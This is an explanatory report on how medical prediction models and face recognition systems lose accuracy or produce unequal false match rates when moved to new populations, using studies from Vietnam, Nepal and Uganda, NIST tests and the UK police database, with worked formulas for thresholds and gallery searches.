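
After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32. Among the next 5,658 people, the referral rate fell from 33% to 25%, and the share of referred people who tested positive rose from 15% to 17%. But the number of cases found per 1,000 people screened fell from 49 to 42. The higher threshold may have missed some of those seven cases, though chance or a change in who came for screening could also explain the drop. The project's data can't show which explanation is right because people with low scores and no symptoms never had a laboratory test. Choosing a threshold to match the old referral rate keeps the workload steady but doesn't show how sensitive the software is.

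### Dengue in Vietnam and Thailand

The tuberculosis scores probably changed with the way people entered each study, and two nearby countries might differ for the same reason. Sangkaew, Cracknell Daniels and colleagues (*Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*, 2026) trained models on 2,245 children with dengue in southern Vietnam to predict dengue shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that 110 of the children developed. They then tested the models on 524 children in Thailand, 36 of whom developed shock.

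A simple logistic regression became less accurate even when moved between two countries in the same region. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 in Thailand, and its calibration slope fell from 0.94 to 0.53. The Thai data included only 36 cases of shock, so the AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, and the true fall could be small. Compared with the WHO's checklist of warning signs, the model reduced the false positive rate in Thailand from 47% to 13% but raised the false negative rate from 6% to 26%. Because the disease can kill within days, the additional missed cases outweigh the reduction in false alarms.

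To measure how different the two groups of children were, the researchers trained another model to predict a child's country from their record. Its AUROC was 0.84, where 0.5 would mean the records were indistinguishable. The main difference may be hospital care rather than nationality. Every Thai child was in hospital, compared with 45% of the Vietnamese children, and children in hospital are harder to tell apart from one another because they are all fairly ill.

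A second set of models, which predicted either shock or moderate plasma leakage (fluid escaping from the blood vessels), supports this reading. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.74 on all the Vietnamese children and 0.62 in Thailand. When Sangkaew and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the hospitalised Vietnamese children, the AUROC was 0.65, so most of the apparent drop in Thailand also appeared among hospitalised children in Vietnam. The study can't attribute the remaining difference to any one cause, because the Thai records are older (1994 to 2008, against 2010 to 2013 for the Vietnamese records) and doctors were more likely to notice plasma leakage in children in hospital than in children at home.

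### Endoscopy images from Nepal

The steepest fall in accuracy in any of these tests was on *SAGE*, a data set of 1,300 endoscopy images from 290 patients at a hospital in Nepal (Oli, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on images from Norway, and then again on images from Norway and Sweden. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the network's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of true findings that it detects). A perfect score is 1.

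| Training images | Network | F1 on images from the same source | F1 on Nepalese images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| GastroVision (Norway, Sweden) | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| GastroVision (Norway, Sweden) | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

All four networks did badly in Nepal. The scores of the two trained only on Norwegian images fell by 0.75 and 0.67. The scores of the two trained on images from two countries fell less, but mainly because they started lower.

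The loss cannot all be attributed to the patients being South Asian, because the data sets are also labelled differently. The European data sets have 23 and 27 categories, and SAGE has 18. The researchers translated one set of labels into the other with the help of specialists, and an image that the network classified correctly under the old scheme could become an error under the new one. The European networks also choose one label per image, whereas a SAGE image can have several, such as a section of the bowel, a polyp and an instrument. If the scoring counts all of them, a network that gives one correct label out of three has a recall of one-third and an F1 of 0.5. The labels are also uncertain, since three medical experts who labelled the same 100 images agreed only moderately on which landmarks the images showed.

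Equipment could matter as much, but nobody can check, because the hospital recorded the endoscope model for only 17% of the images. The hospital also kept only the images a doctor thought worth saving, which probably made them harder than a typical set.

One result suggests that the European training was still useful. Oli and colleagues took the networks trained on Norwegian images, replaced the final layer that assigns the labels, and trained them further on the Nepalese images of about 200 patients. They measured the results by mean average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and then averages it over the categories. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both scored 0.40, compared with 0.18 and 0.30 respectively without the Norwegian images. So the networks had learned features that also apply in Nepal, and part of the original failure probably came from how they turned those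 features into labels. But 0.40 is still low, and the small, difficult data set may be lowering every score.

In brain scans, too, a difference caused by the amount of training data can look like a difference between populations. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (2026) found that most of the large pretrained models it tested were not inherently biased towards patients from high-resource countries. Enlarging the training set from one such country made the models much better at outlining structures in the scans, and the paper concluded that data sets from high-resource countries give better results mainly because they are bigger.

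### Skin tone or skin disease

Skin images offer the clearest case of a group with a small share of the training data. Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, tested Skin Image Search, an app that suggests five possible diagnoses for a photograph. Its developer, First Derm, trained it on 63,237 images, an estimated 5% to 10% of which showed black skin. First Derm reported that the five suggestions included the correct diagnosis 69.9% of the time. In the Ugandan test, they did so for 17% of 123 photographs from patients of a telehealth service, all with the darkest skin type.

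The researchers blame the lack of dark skin in the training data. But the Ugandan patients also had different diseases. Fungal infections were the largest group, with 33 photographs, and the app got none of them right. Without those photographs its score would rise only to 23%, so fungal infections can't explain the whole gap. The app recognised dermatitis on the same skin type in 80% of cases, although that figure rests on about a dozen photographs at most. General practitioners made the reference diagnoses by looking at the photographs, and some of those diagnoses may be wrong. The test included no light-skinned Ugandan patients for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of disease.

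In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of disease mix and skin tone using two US data sets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. A network trained on 35,346 images, mostly of skin cancers and other growths, scored 0.62 on similar images. It scored 0.21 on photographs dominated by conditions like eczema and infections, where guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. To isolate skin tone, they used 656 images of comparable diagnoses in light, medium and dark skin. Across four networks, the gap between the best and worst skin tone was 0.10 to 0.18, and the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin.

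These results suggest that disease matters more than skin tone, though the two drops aren't on the same scale. The skin-tone test had only two possible answers, malignant or benign, and each skin tone had just 55 to 77 test images, so the best and worst groups would differ somewhat by chance even if the network were equally accurate on all skin tones. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) also traces much of a dermatology model's loss of accuracy in Californian clinics to a different mix of conditions. But *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found an AUROC 0.07 lower for darker skin. Skin tone can have a real effect that is still smaller than the effect of unfamiliar diseases.

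The underrepresented group in the training data may be patients with eczema or scabies, whatever their skin tone. More photographs of cancers on dark skin would do little to help them. *PASSION for Dermatology* (2024) adds some of the missing data, with 4,901 images of 1,653 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, covering eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo.

A clinic may not need thousands of its own images to start adapting a network. Kunwor and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, using 70 labelled images, ten from each of seven categories. With DermLIP, a network trained on a wide range of skin conditions, balanced accuracy was 0.41, slightly better than the 0.36 with the full training set. With the cancer-trained network it was 0.19, so local labels were not enough to make up for a poor starting point. Even 0.41 is much too low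 for a clinic to rely on.

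## False matches at a threshold set on another population

The tuberculosis software needed a lower threshold in South Africa because people with the disease scored lower there than in earlier studies. Face recognition more often needs a higher threshold. If strangers in the new population score higher against each other than strangers in the vendor's test population, then at the old threshold the system accepts more impostors than the vendor promised.

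### How a vendor chooses the threshold

Each vendor defines its own scale for similarity scores, so a score means little by itself. *Face Recognition*, a 2026 presentation by Patrick Grother of NIST, gives an example with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the same pair at 0.56 but failed to match them, because about one in 500 pairs of strangers reach that score with that algorithm.

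To choose a threshold, a vendor runs a large number of impostor comparisons and sorts the scores. With a million comparisons and a target FMR of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the 100th highest score. In symbols,

*T* = *Q*(1 − target FMR)

where *Q*(*p*) is the score that a fraction *p* of the impostor comparisons fall below. Operators typically aim for an FMR between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Apple gives a figure of about 1 in a million for its Face ID, and warns that the chance of a false match is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13.

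Suppose a vendor tests its software on group A and finds that similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. For a target false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 67.2. In group B the curve has the same shape, but its average is a few points higher.

| Target FMR on group A | Threshold | FMR on B if its scores are 5 points higher | FMR on B if its scores are 10 points higher |
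|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 67.2 | 6.4 times the target | 33 times the target |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 77.5 | 10.5 times the target | 87 times the target |

A small shift has a large effect because false matches come from the high-score end of the curve, where the number of pairs falls steeply as the score rises. The stricter threshold increases the ratio between the groups but reduces B's false matches. With a shift of 5 points, they fall from 643 to about 11 per million comparisons, so a buyer should look at the rates as well as the ratio.

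### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran their 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and kept to 24 countries that have had relatively little long-distance immigration.

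With one threshold for everyone, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. With some Chinese-developed algorithms, East Asians were not among the groups with the highest rates. Rates for South Asians and Central Americans were slightly lower than the highest, but still high. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and old people.

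The bell-curve example helps explain why false matches varied so much more than missed ones. Suppose two photographs of the same person score 90 on average, again with a standard deviation of 10. At a threshold of 67.2, the system misses 1.1% of these pairs. If same-person scores in another group were 5 points lower, it would miss 3.7%, or 3.3 times as many. A 5-point shift in the scores of strangers multiplies the FMR by 6 to 10, because the threshold is much further from the middle of their curve than from the middle of the same-person curve.

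Researchers can easily hide this effect by accident if they compare groups at the same FMR instead of at the same threshold, a practice that Grother and colleagues criticise in academic studies. In the example, they would use a threshold of 67.2 for group A and 72.2 for group B, and might conclude that the system works equally well for both. An operator who uses 67.2 for everyone would get 6.4 times as many false matches in B.

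The algorithms in the 2019 study are all at least seven years old, and they were prototypes that vendors did not necessarily sell. The study is useful mainly for showing that the problem was common and that its size depended heavily on the algorithm.

### False match rates since then

In 2022 NIST was considering how to summarise these differences in one number. The leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, which keeps one very high rate from dominating the average. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, this ratio was between 1 and 2 for almost every algorithm's false non-match rate, but for the false match rate it ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

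The vendor Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates (FMRs) for men and women across the Black and white test groups. Its worst group still had an FMR 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both can be true because NIST also tests other regions and ages, and equal rates in the groups a vendor chooses to mention are weak evidence about the rest.

NIST keeps a table of results for every algorithm that vendors submit. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 30 false matches per million impostor comparisons. It then measures the FMR within 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, by comparing strangers from the same group. One column gives the ratio of the East African FMR to the East European FMR, each a geometric mean over the ten combinations of age and sex. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,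 persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the leading algorithms had changed in NIST's September 2026 update but the differences between groups remained.

Grother's June 2026 presentation shows how large these differences can be for one recent algorithm from Innovatrics. The figures are for men aged 20 to 35, at NIST's usual threshold for an overall false match rate of 30 per million. Each row covers pairs of men born in the same country.

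| Country of birth | False match rate | False matches per million impostor comparisons | Compared with Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 42 | 1 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 269 | 6.5 times |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,700 | 372 | 8.9 times |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 380 | 9.1 times |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,200 | 447 | 11 times |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 631 | 15 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 646 | 15 times |

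The Kenyan false match rate is about 11 times the East European rate if Russia and Ukraine are averaged with Poland. This is not quite NIST's East African ratio, which also covers women and other ages, and another algorithm could do much better or worse. If similarity scores between different people follow a bell curve, shifting them by only about half a standard deviation produces a ninefold gap in false match rates.

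If a Kenyan bank used this algorithm to open accounts remotely, by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity card, it would accept 372 of every million attempts by young Kenyan men using other young Kenyan men's cards. The equivalent figure in Poland would be 42. The vendor set the threshold using an overall rate of 30 in a million.

The number of successful frauds also depends on how many impostors try. If the bank makes 10 million checks a year and one in 1,000 is an impostor, there are 10,000 impostor attempts and about four succeed, compared with 0.4 at the Polish rate. The bank might reasonably accept four a year. A gang with thousands of stolen cards could succeed more often by choosing cards whose owners look like its members.

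### Which strangers the vendor compared

Of the 22 countries in Grother's chart, only Russia had a false match rate below the nominal 30 per million. The comparisons behind that overall rate probably included many pairs of people from different regions, ages or sexes, who seldom match. In the same chart, Kenyan men falsely matched Polish men at most once in a million comparisons.

The vendor's choice of pairs therefore matters a lot. Grother and colleagues cite a test for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers by age, sex and race gave a false match rate about 100 times as high as pairing them at random. Matched pairs are usually the better guide to fraud, since a young man is unlikely to try to pass as an old woman.

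Random pairing also makes a small group almost disappear from the result. If *p* is group B's share of the people in the test, then

FMR = (1 − *p*)² × FMR within A + *p*² × FMR within B + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × FMR between A and B

Suppose a vendor tests the Innovatrics algorithm on young men, 90% of them born in Poland and 10% in Kenya. Only 1% of random pairs consist of two Kenyans, so these pairs add 3.7 false matches per million to a total of about 38. In a country where the shares are reversed, 81% of pairs consist of two Kenyans and the total is about 302 per million, eight times as many. A group with 10% of the population had 10% of the weight in the earlier formula for average error, but it has only 1% here because both people in a pair have to belong to it.

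### Raising the threshold locally

The simplest remedy is to reset the threshold using data from the new population. Grother and colleagues list a higher threshold among the measures that might reduce differences in false positives, along with more diverse training data, a search for features that could tell even twins apart, and combining iris scans with face images. They reject giving each user a separate threshold.

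In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold from 67.2 to 72.2 restores group B's FMR to 1 in 10,000, but a higher threshold wrongly rejects more people. How many more depends on whether B's same-person scores are also higher than A's.

| | Threshold 67.2 | Threshold 72.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches in A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 81,000 |
| False matches in B | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Missed matches in A | 1.1% | 3.7% |
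| Missed matches in B, if same-person scores equal A's | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Missed matches in B, if same-person scores are 5 points higher | 0.3% | 1.1% |

If all of B's scores are 5 points higher than A's, the new threshold gives B the same two error rates that A had before. Members of A who live in or visit the new country now fail the check more often than anyone else.

Grother and colleagues cite a study of US mugshots in which Krishnapriya and colleagues found more false matches but fewer missed matches among African Americans than among white people. Raising the threshold to reduce those false matches would mostly take away African Americans' advantage in missed matches. But in the 2019 mugshot tests, Asian and American Indian people had both high miss rates and more false matches than white people, so for them a higher threshold would raise miss rates that were already too high.

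The number of extra missed matches from a stricter threshold also depends on the algorithm. False negative rates in the 2019 study ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%. An accurate algorithm separates strangers from same-person pairs so well that raising the threshold adds few misses, so choosing a better algorithm may be a buyer's best way to limit them.

Some deployments shouldn't raise the threshold at all. Grother and colleagues point out that if impostors almost never try to get in, only the false negative rate matters. If that rate rose from 1.1% to 3.7%, a programme the size of India's food scheme for mothers and children, which has 47.3 million beneficiaries, would turn away about 1.2 million more people on the first attempt. Only a serious fraud problem would justify that.

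Setting a local threshold takes less data than recalibrating a medical model, because a tester can pair every person with every other. One photograph each of 1,000 local men of similar age gives 499,500 impostor comparisons. For a target false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the 50th highest score. Measuring how often that threshold rejects true matches takes more work, since the tester needs two photographs of each person, preferably taken some time apart.

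A sample of 1,000 faces can't confirm that a system meets a very strict false match target. If a tester sees no false matches in *N* independent comparisons, the true rate is probably below 3/*N* (the **rule of three**). Comparing every pair of 1,000 faces gives 499,500 comparisons, which would put the limit at about 6 per million. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each face appears in 999 of them, so the real limit is higher.

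The local photographs also have to be checked for duplicates and close relatives. Grother notes that very high scores between supposed strangers often come from siblings, twins, or one person enrolled under two identities. With a target of 30 false matches per million, only 15 of the 499,500 pairs should score above the threshold. If ten of the 1,000 people are undetected duplicates of others in the sample, their pairs will account for ten of those 15, and the tester will set the threshold too high.

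The photographs used to set the threshold should also come from the cameras that the system will use. Grother shows that an algorithm can give two strangers a high score when one image measures only 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches become more common as faces turn away from the camera. A threshold that works for passport portraits may therefore be too low for street cameras, regardless of who is photographed.

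### The dispute over the British police database

British police raised a threshold for this reason in 2024 and reversed the decision a month later. Their facial recognition system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test, police run around 25,000 searches a month with an algorithm from Cognitec. The images they search with usually come from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media. A trained operator looks at any faces the system returns, and an investigating officer then checks the match and looks for other evidence.

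The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. At one of the lower threshold settings, the FPIR (the share of searches for people outside the database that still return a match) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings.

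Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents describing these decisions, and the public learned of them in December 2025, a week after the Home Office published the test results.

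Those percentages don't show how many of the lost results were correct. False matches at the laboratory's rates could explain only a small part of the drop. Even if every search were for a Black person who was not in the database, the system would return a match for only 5.5% of searches, and the drop was 42 percentage points. So either most of the lost results were correct, or police searches produce many more false matches than the laboratory's did. The second is possible because security camera images are often blurred or taken from an angle, and because the police may use a lower threshold than the one behind the 5.5%. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use.

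Someone with the images could settle this by checking a few hundred of the lost results by hand. If most were real leads, the forces had a serious argument, because the stricter setting would have left many offenders unidentified. If most were false, the forces were complaining about losing bad leads.

The Home Office replied that people make every decision, that the system's results are intelligence rather than evidence, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also said that at the setting police use, the system returns a match in more than 99% of searches where the person is in the database. That figure measures missed matches, so it isn't relevant to a complaint about false ones. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false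 match. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told them that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office planned to replace the algorithm in 2026. It had bought a new one, which it said police could use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", and planned an operational trial early in the year. It expected the police inspectorate to begin its inspection by the end of March.

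The new algorithm could lead to the same dispute. The old one also had a setting at which the differences between groups were much smaller, but police abandoned that setting because it returned too few matches. The important figure is how many true matches the new algorithm finds at its fair setting on the kind of images police use, and the Home Office's summary doesn't include it.

The British case shows the effect of applying one threshold to groups whose scores differ, but Black and Asian people are minorities in Britain. At the laboratory's rates, the average FPIR is 0.5% if 90% of the searches for people outside the database are for white people, 5% for Asian people and 5% for Black people. If 90% are for Black people, 5% for Asian people and 5% for white people, it is 5.2%, ten times as high. Even that is probably too low for a country with a Black majority, because most of the faces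 in its database would also be Black.

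## False matches when searching a gallery of local faces

A search compares the probe with many stored faces, so a false match that is rare in a single comparison can be common in a search. If the FMR is 1 in 10,000, a search of 100 faces has about a 1% chance of returning a stranger, and a search of 10,000 faces has about a 63% chance. Large searches therefore need much stricter thresholds than phones or banks do. Grother and colleagues calculate that a gallery of a million faces needs an FMR of about 1 in 100 million to keep the FPIR at 1%.

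The number of false matches depends on the gallery's makeup as well as its size, because most false matches are between people of the same group. In a country where 90% of people belong to group B, most of the faces in a police database or a shop's watchlist will probably belong to B too. Each B probe is then compared with many more faces that it could plausibly match. Researchers call this the **watchlist imbalance effect**.

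The effect can be severe even in a tiny gallery. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, the Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched pairs of Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons at the same threshold. At that rate, searching a gallery of 100 such women for other Nigerian women over 65 would return a stranger about 75% of the time. No sensible operator would search at that threshold, but a stricter threshold usually leaves a large gap between groups.

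### How to count false matches in a mixed gallery

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, starts with the simple case in which everyone has the same FMR:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR

*N* is the number of faces in the gallery. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − FMR of not producing a false match, so the probability that none does is (1 − FMR)^N. The approximation on the right works well when *N* × FMR is much smaller than 1.

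When FMRs differ between groups, each probe group needs its own calculation:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

The expected number of false positives is then

NFP = Σᵢ pᵢ × FPIRᵢ ≈ pᵀ × FMR × n

The symbols are:

- *i* is the group of the person being searched for, and *j* is the group of a person in the gallery.
- FPIRᵢ is the FPIR of searches for people in group *i*.
- FMRᵢⱼ is the FMR between people from group *i* and people from group *j*, at the threshold the operator uses.
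- *n*ⱼ is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery.
- *p*ᵢ is the number of searches for people from group *i* who are not in the gallery.
- NFP is the total number of searches that return a false match.
- ∏ⱼ and Σⱼ mean multiplying and adding over all the groups in the gallery.

In the last formula, *n* and *p* are lists with one number per group, and FMR is a square table with a row for each probe group and a column for each gallery group. The small T means *p* is written as a row. Dividing NFP by the total number of searches gives the overall FPIR.

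NIST's slides give an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. The FPIR is about 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 20% for a search for a woman (18% by the exact formula) and about 0.8% for a search for a man. At the approximate rates, 1,000 searches for each sex would produce about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men. Women are a minority of this gallery, but their FPIR is about 25 times the men's because their higher FMR outweighs their smaller numbers.

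If the FMR were the same for every pair of people, whatever their groups, the formula would depend on the gallery's size but not its mix of groups. This condition does not hold for faces, although according to NIST, researchers widely believe that it holds for fingerprints and irises.

Two groups with equal false match rates (FMRs) can have different false positive identification rates (FPIRs) when one group makes up most of the gallery. For example, if the FMR is 0.05% within group A, 0.05% within group B and 0.001% between them, a gallery of 90 people from B and 10 from A gives an FPIR of 4.4% for B probes and 0.6% for A probes. A vendor can therefore advertise equal FMRs for a system that falsely flags people from B about seven times as often as people from A.

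### The same system before and after a move

*The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) reports measurements of the false match rates (FMRs) used in the formula. At one fixed threshold, the FMR was 0.166% between two dark-skinned people, 0.021% between two light-skinned people and 0.004% between a dark-skinned and a light-skinned person.

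Suppose a gallery has 100 people, 10 of them dark-skinned. A dark-skinned probe is compared with 10 dark-skinned faces and 90 light-skinned ones, so its FPIR is about 10 × 0.166% + 90 × 0.004% = 2.0%. A light-skinned probe's FPIR is about 90 × 0.021% + 10 × 0.004% = 1.9%. Dark-skinned pairs match falsely about eight times as often as light-skinned pairs, but the gallery has so few dark-skinned faces that an evaluator testing the system on it would find almost no gap between the groups.

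Now suppose an operator in another country uses the same software and threshold with a gallery of 90 dark-skinned people and 10 light-skinned people. The FPIR is 13.9% for a dark-skinned probe and 0.6% for a light-skinned one. If 90% of the searches are also for dark-skinned people, the overall FPIR rises from 1.9% to 12.6%.

The increase requires both the gallery and the searches to change. These are the overall rates for each combination:

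| | 10% of searches for dark-skinned people | 90% of searches for dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of gallery dark-skinned | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 90% of gallery dark-skinned | 1.9% | 12.6% |

The lower left combination could occur in a mostly light-skinned city where police have arrested and photographed dark-skinned people far more often than others. Dark-skinned people there have an FPIR of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for light-skinned people. An operator who tracked only the overall rate would miss this difference, because that rate is the same as in the balanced-looking system.

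The move also makes each alert less likely to be correct. Suppose a camera system scans 100,000 people, one in 1,000 of them is in the gallery, and the system recognises 90% of those. It produces 90 correct alerts in either country. With an FPIR of 1.9%, it also produces about 1,900 false alerts, so about one alert in 22 is correct. With an FPIR of 12.6%, about one in 140 is correct. Staff who learned at home how much to trust an alert would trust alerts far too much after the move.

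To bring the FPIR for dark-skinned people back to 1.9%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until that group's FMR fell from 0.166% to about 0.021%, an eightfold cut. NIST's slides recommend setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest FPIR. Raising the threshold increases missed matches, as it does in one-to-one checks.

### How well the formula fits real searches

Drozdowski and colleagues checked the formula against actual searches. They used MORPH, an academic set of face photos labelled by sex, race and age. They kept only images that roughly met passport standards and removed twins, duplicates and wrongly labelled images, which left about 13,000 people. They ran the searches with ArcFace, an open-source algorithm trained on photos of celebrities, at a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 0.1%. They built galleries of up to 2,000 people in which 10%, 25%, 50%,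 75% or 90% were dark-skinned, varied the share of women in the same way, and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table compares the formula with the measured results for galleries of 100 people. Each measured figure is the formula's value minus the error that Drozdowski and colleagues report. The overall rates are calculated on the assumption that the searches have the same mix as the gallery.

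| Searches | Formula, 10% dark-skinned | Measured, 10% dark-skinned | Formula, 90% dark-skinned | Measured, 90% dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For dark-skinned people | 2.0% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 12.3% |
| For light-skinned people | 1.9% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Overall | 1.9% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

The two groups' rates are nearly equal before the move only in the formula. In the real searches, light-skinned people had twice the false match rate of dark-skinned people when the gallery was 90% light-skinned. The home test is therefore even more misleading, since it would suggest that dark-skinned people had no cause for concern. After the move, dark-skinned people's rate was about 18 times that of light-skinned people. The overall rate roughly tripled, whereas the formula gives a more than sixfold rise.

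For dark-skinned men and women, the formula always gave rates that were too high. The error grew with gallery size at first and reached 24 percentage points for women in some of the larger galleries. This is probably because the formula treats the comparisons within a search as independent, but some faces resemble many others, so false matches tend to occur in the same searches. For example, if 1,000 searches produce 150 false matches, the FPIR is 15% if each match is in a different search, but 5% if they come three to a search.

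The formula underestimated the rates for light-skinned people by up to 13.7 percentage points. Bunching can't explain this, because it only lowers the FPIR. The FPIR can't exceed the sum of the FMRs over the whole gallery, no matter how the matches are distributed. That sum is 1.9% in the first gallery, but the measured rate was 3.7%. Light-skinned people in these galleries must therefore have matched one another at least about twice as often as the 0.021% measured earlier. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that the low starting rate or a few pairs of lookalikes could be responsible, and a few pairs would be enough to double an FMR that low.

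A group with a lower false match rate (FMR) can still have a higher false positive identification rate (FPIR) when it makes up most of the gallery. In the experiment on sex, women falsely matched women in 0.414% of comparisons, and men falsely matched men in 0.115%. But in a gallery of 90 men and 10 women, the measured FPIR was about 8.8% for men and 6.2% for women.

Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that the formula is imprecise about the rates but very accurate about the ratio between groups. That is a bit generous, since the formula missed a twofold gap in the first gallery. It correctly predicted the direction and rough size of the change after the move, which is what a buyer most needs to know. The study used one algorithm, small galleries and a threshold too lenient for large searches, so its percentages don't apply to a modern police system.

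### What NIST's search tests leave out

NIST now publishes false positive identification rates (FPIRs) by group for the search algorithms that vendors submit. Its gallery contains border-crossing photographs of 349,746 people born in four regions, and its probes are good-quality application photographs. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women return a false match.

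The gap between groups varies widely by algorithm. In one case from the slides, the FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women, which would put the rate for East Asian women at about 40%. In another, the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times that for East European women, which would put it at about 3.8%. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

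These figures depend on who is in NIST's gallery. It holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman compares her with 3.4 times as many women from her own group. Dividing the 200-fold gap by 3.4 leaves about a 60-fold gap in the underlying false match rate (FMR). NIST publishes a similar correction, which it calls the implied FMR.

For West Africans the gallery has the opposite effect. They make up only 6.5% of the people in it (22,838). In an all-West African gallery of the same size, each West African probe would be compared with about 15 times as many faces from its own group. An FPIR of 3.8% would rise to about 45% at the same threshold, assuming that the algorithm follows the formula and that all the false matches were with other West Africans. NIST warns that its FPIR table doesn't carry over to other galleries, which matters for a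 buyer in Lagos.

In a large gallery, raising the threshold enough to make false matches rare can also reject many true matches. Grother and colleagues found that one 2019 algorithm missed half of the true matches in US mugshots when the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was held to 1 in 10,000. They attribute this to high scores between different people who look alike, probably including twins and siblings. Their data covered a few percent of American adults, whereas a gallery covering most of a country's adults would contain nearly everyone's siblings.

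More local faces in the gallery can also make the right person harder to find when police use no threshold and look at the most similar faces. In the 2019 tests, searches for white women were more likely than searches for white men to put the right person near the top of the list, but this was less true for black women. Grother and colleagues suggest that strangers with high scores may push the right woman out of first place. This would happen more often in a gallery with more lookalikes, and a person reviewing a list of 50 faces would see more plausible wrong matches.

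### Search algorithms that keep the rate steady

Most search algorithms compare the probe with each face separately and sort the scores, as the formula assumes. According to NIST's 2022 note, a significant minority don't. For some of these, FPIR stays almost flat as the gallery grows and differs much less between groups.

One method is **score normalisation**, which adjusts each score based on the probe's other scores. Suppose that two searches both have a best score of 70, and the next three scores are 69, 68 and 68 in the first search and 52, 51 and 50 in the second. Both best scores pass a plain threshold of 67. Normalisation lowers the 70 in the first search, because the probe resembles many people in the gallery and none stands out. In an illustration from NIST, normalisation raises the best score from 9.8 to 10.0 and lowers the next two from 6.6 and 6.0 to 5.0 and 4.8.

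Such an algorithm can cope with a local gallery because adding thousands of local faces raises both the best wrong score and the scores just behind it, so the best one stands out no more than before. A group whose members generally score high against one another benefits in the same way.

Other algorithms arrange the gallery into a graph or tree in advance and compare the probe with only a fraction of the faces. NIST's slides list flat false positive rates as a possible advantage of these designs. But Grother and colleagues caution that skipping comparisons doesn't by itself reduce false positives, because the software still searches for the most similar faces.

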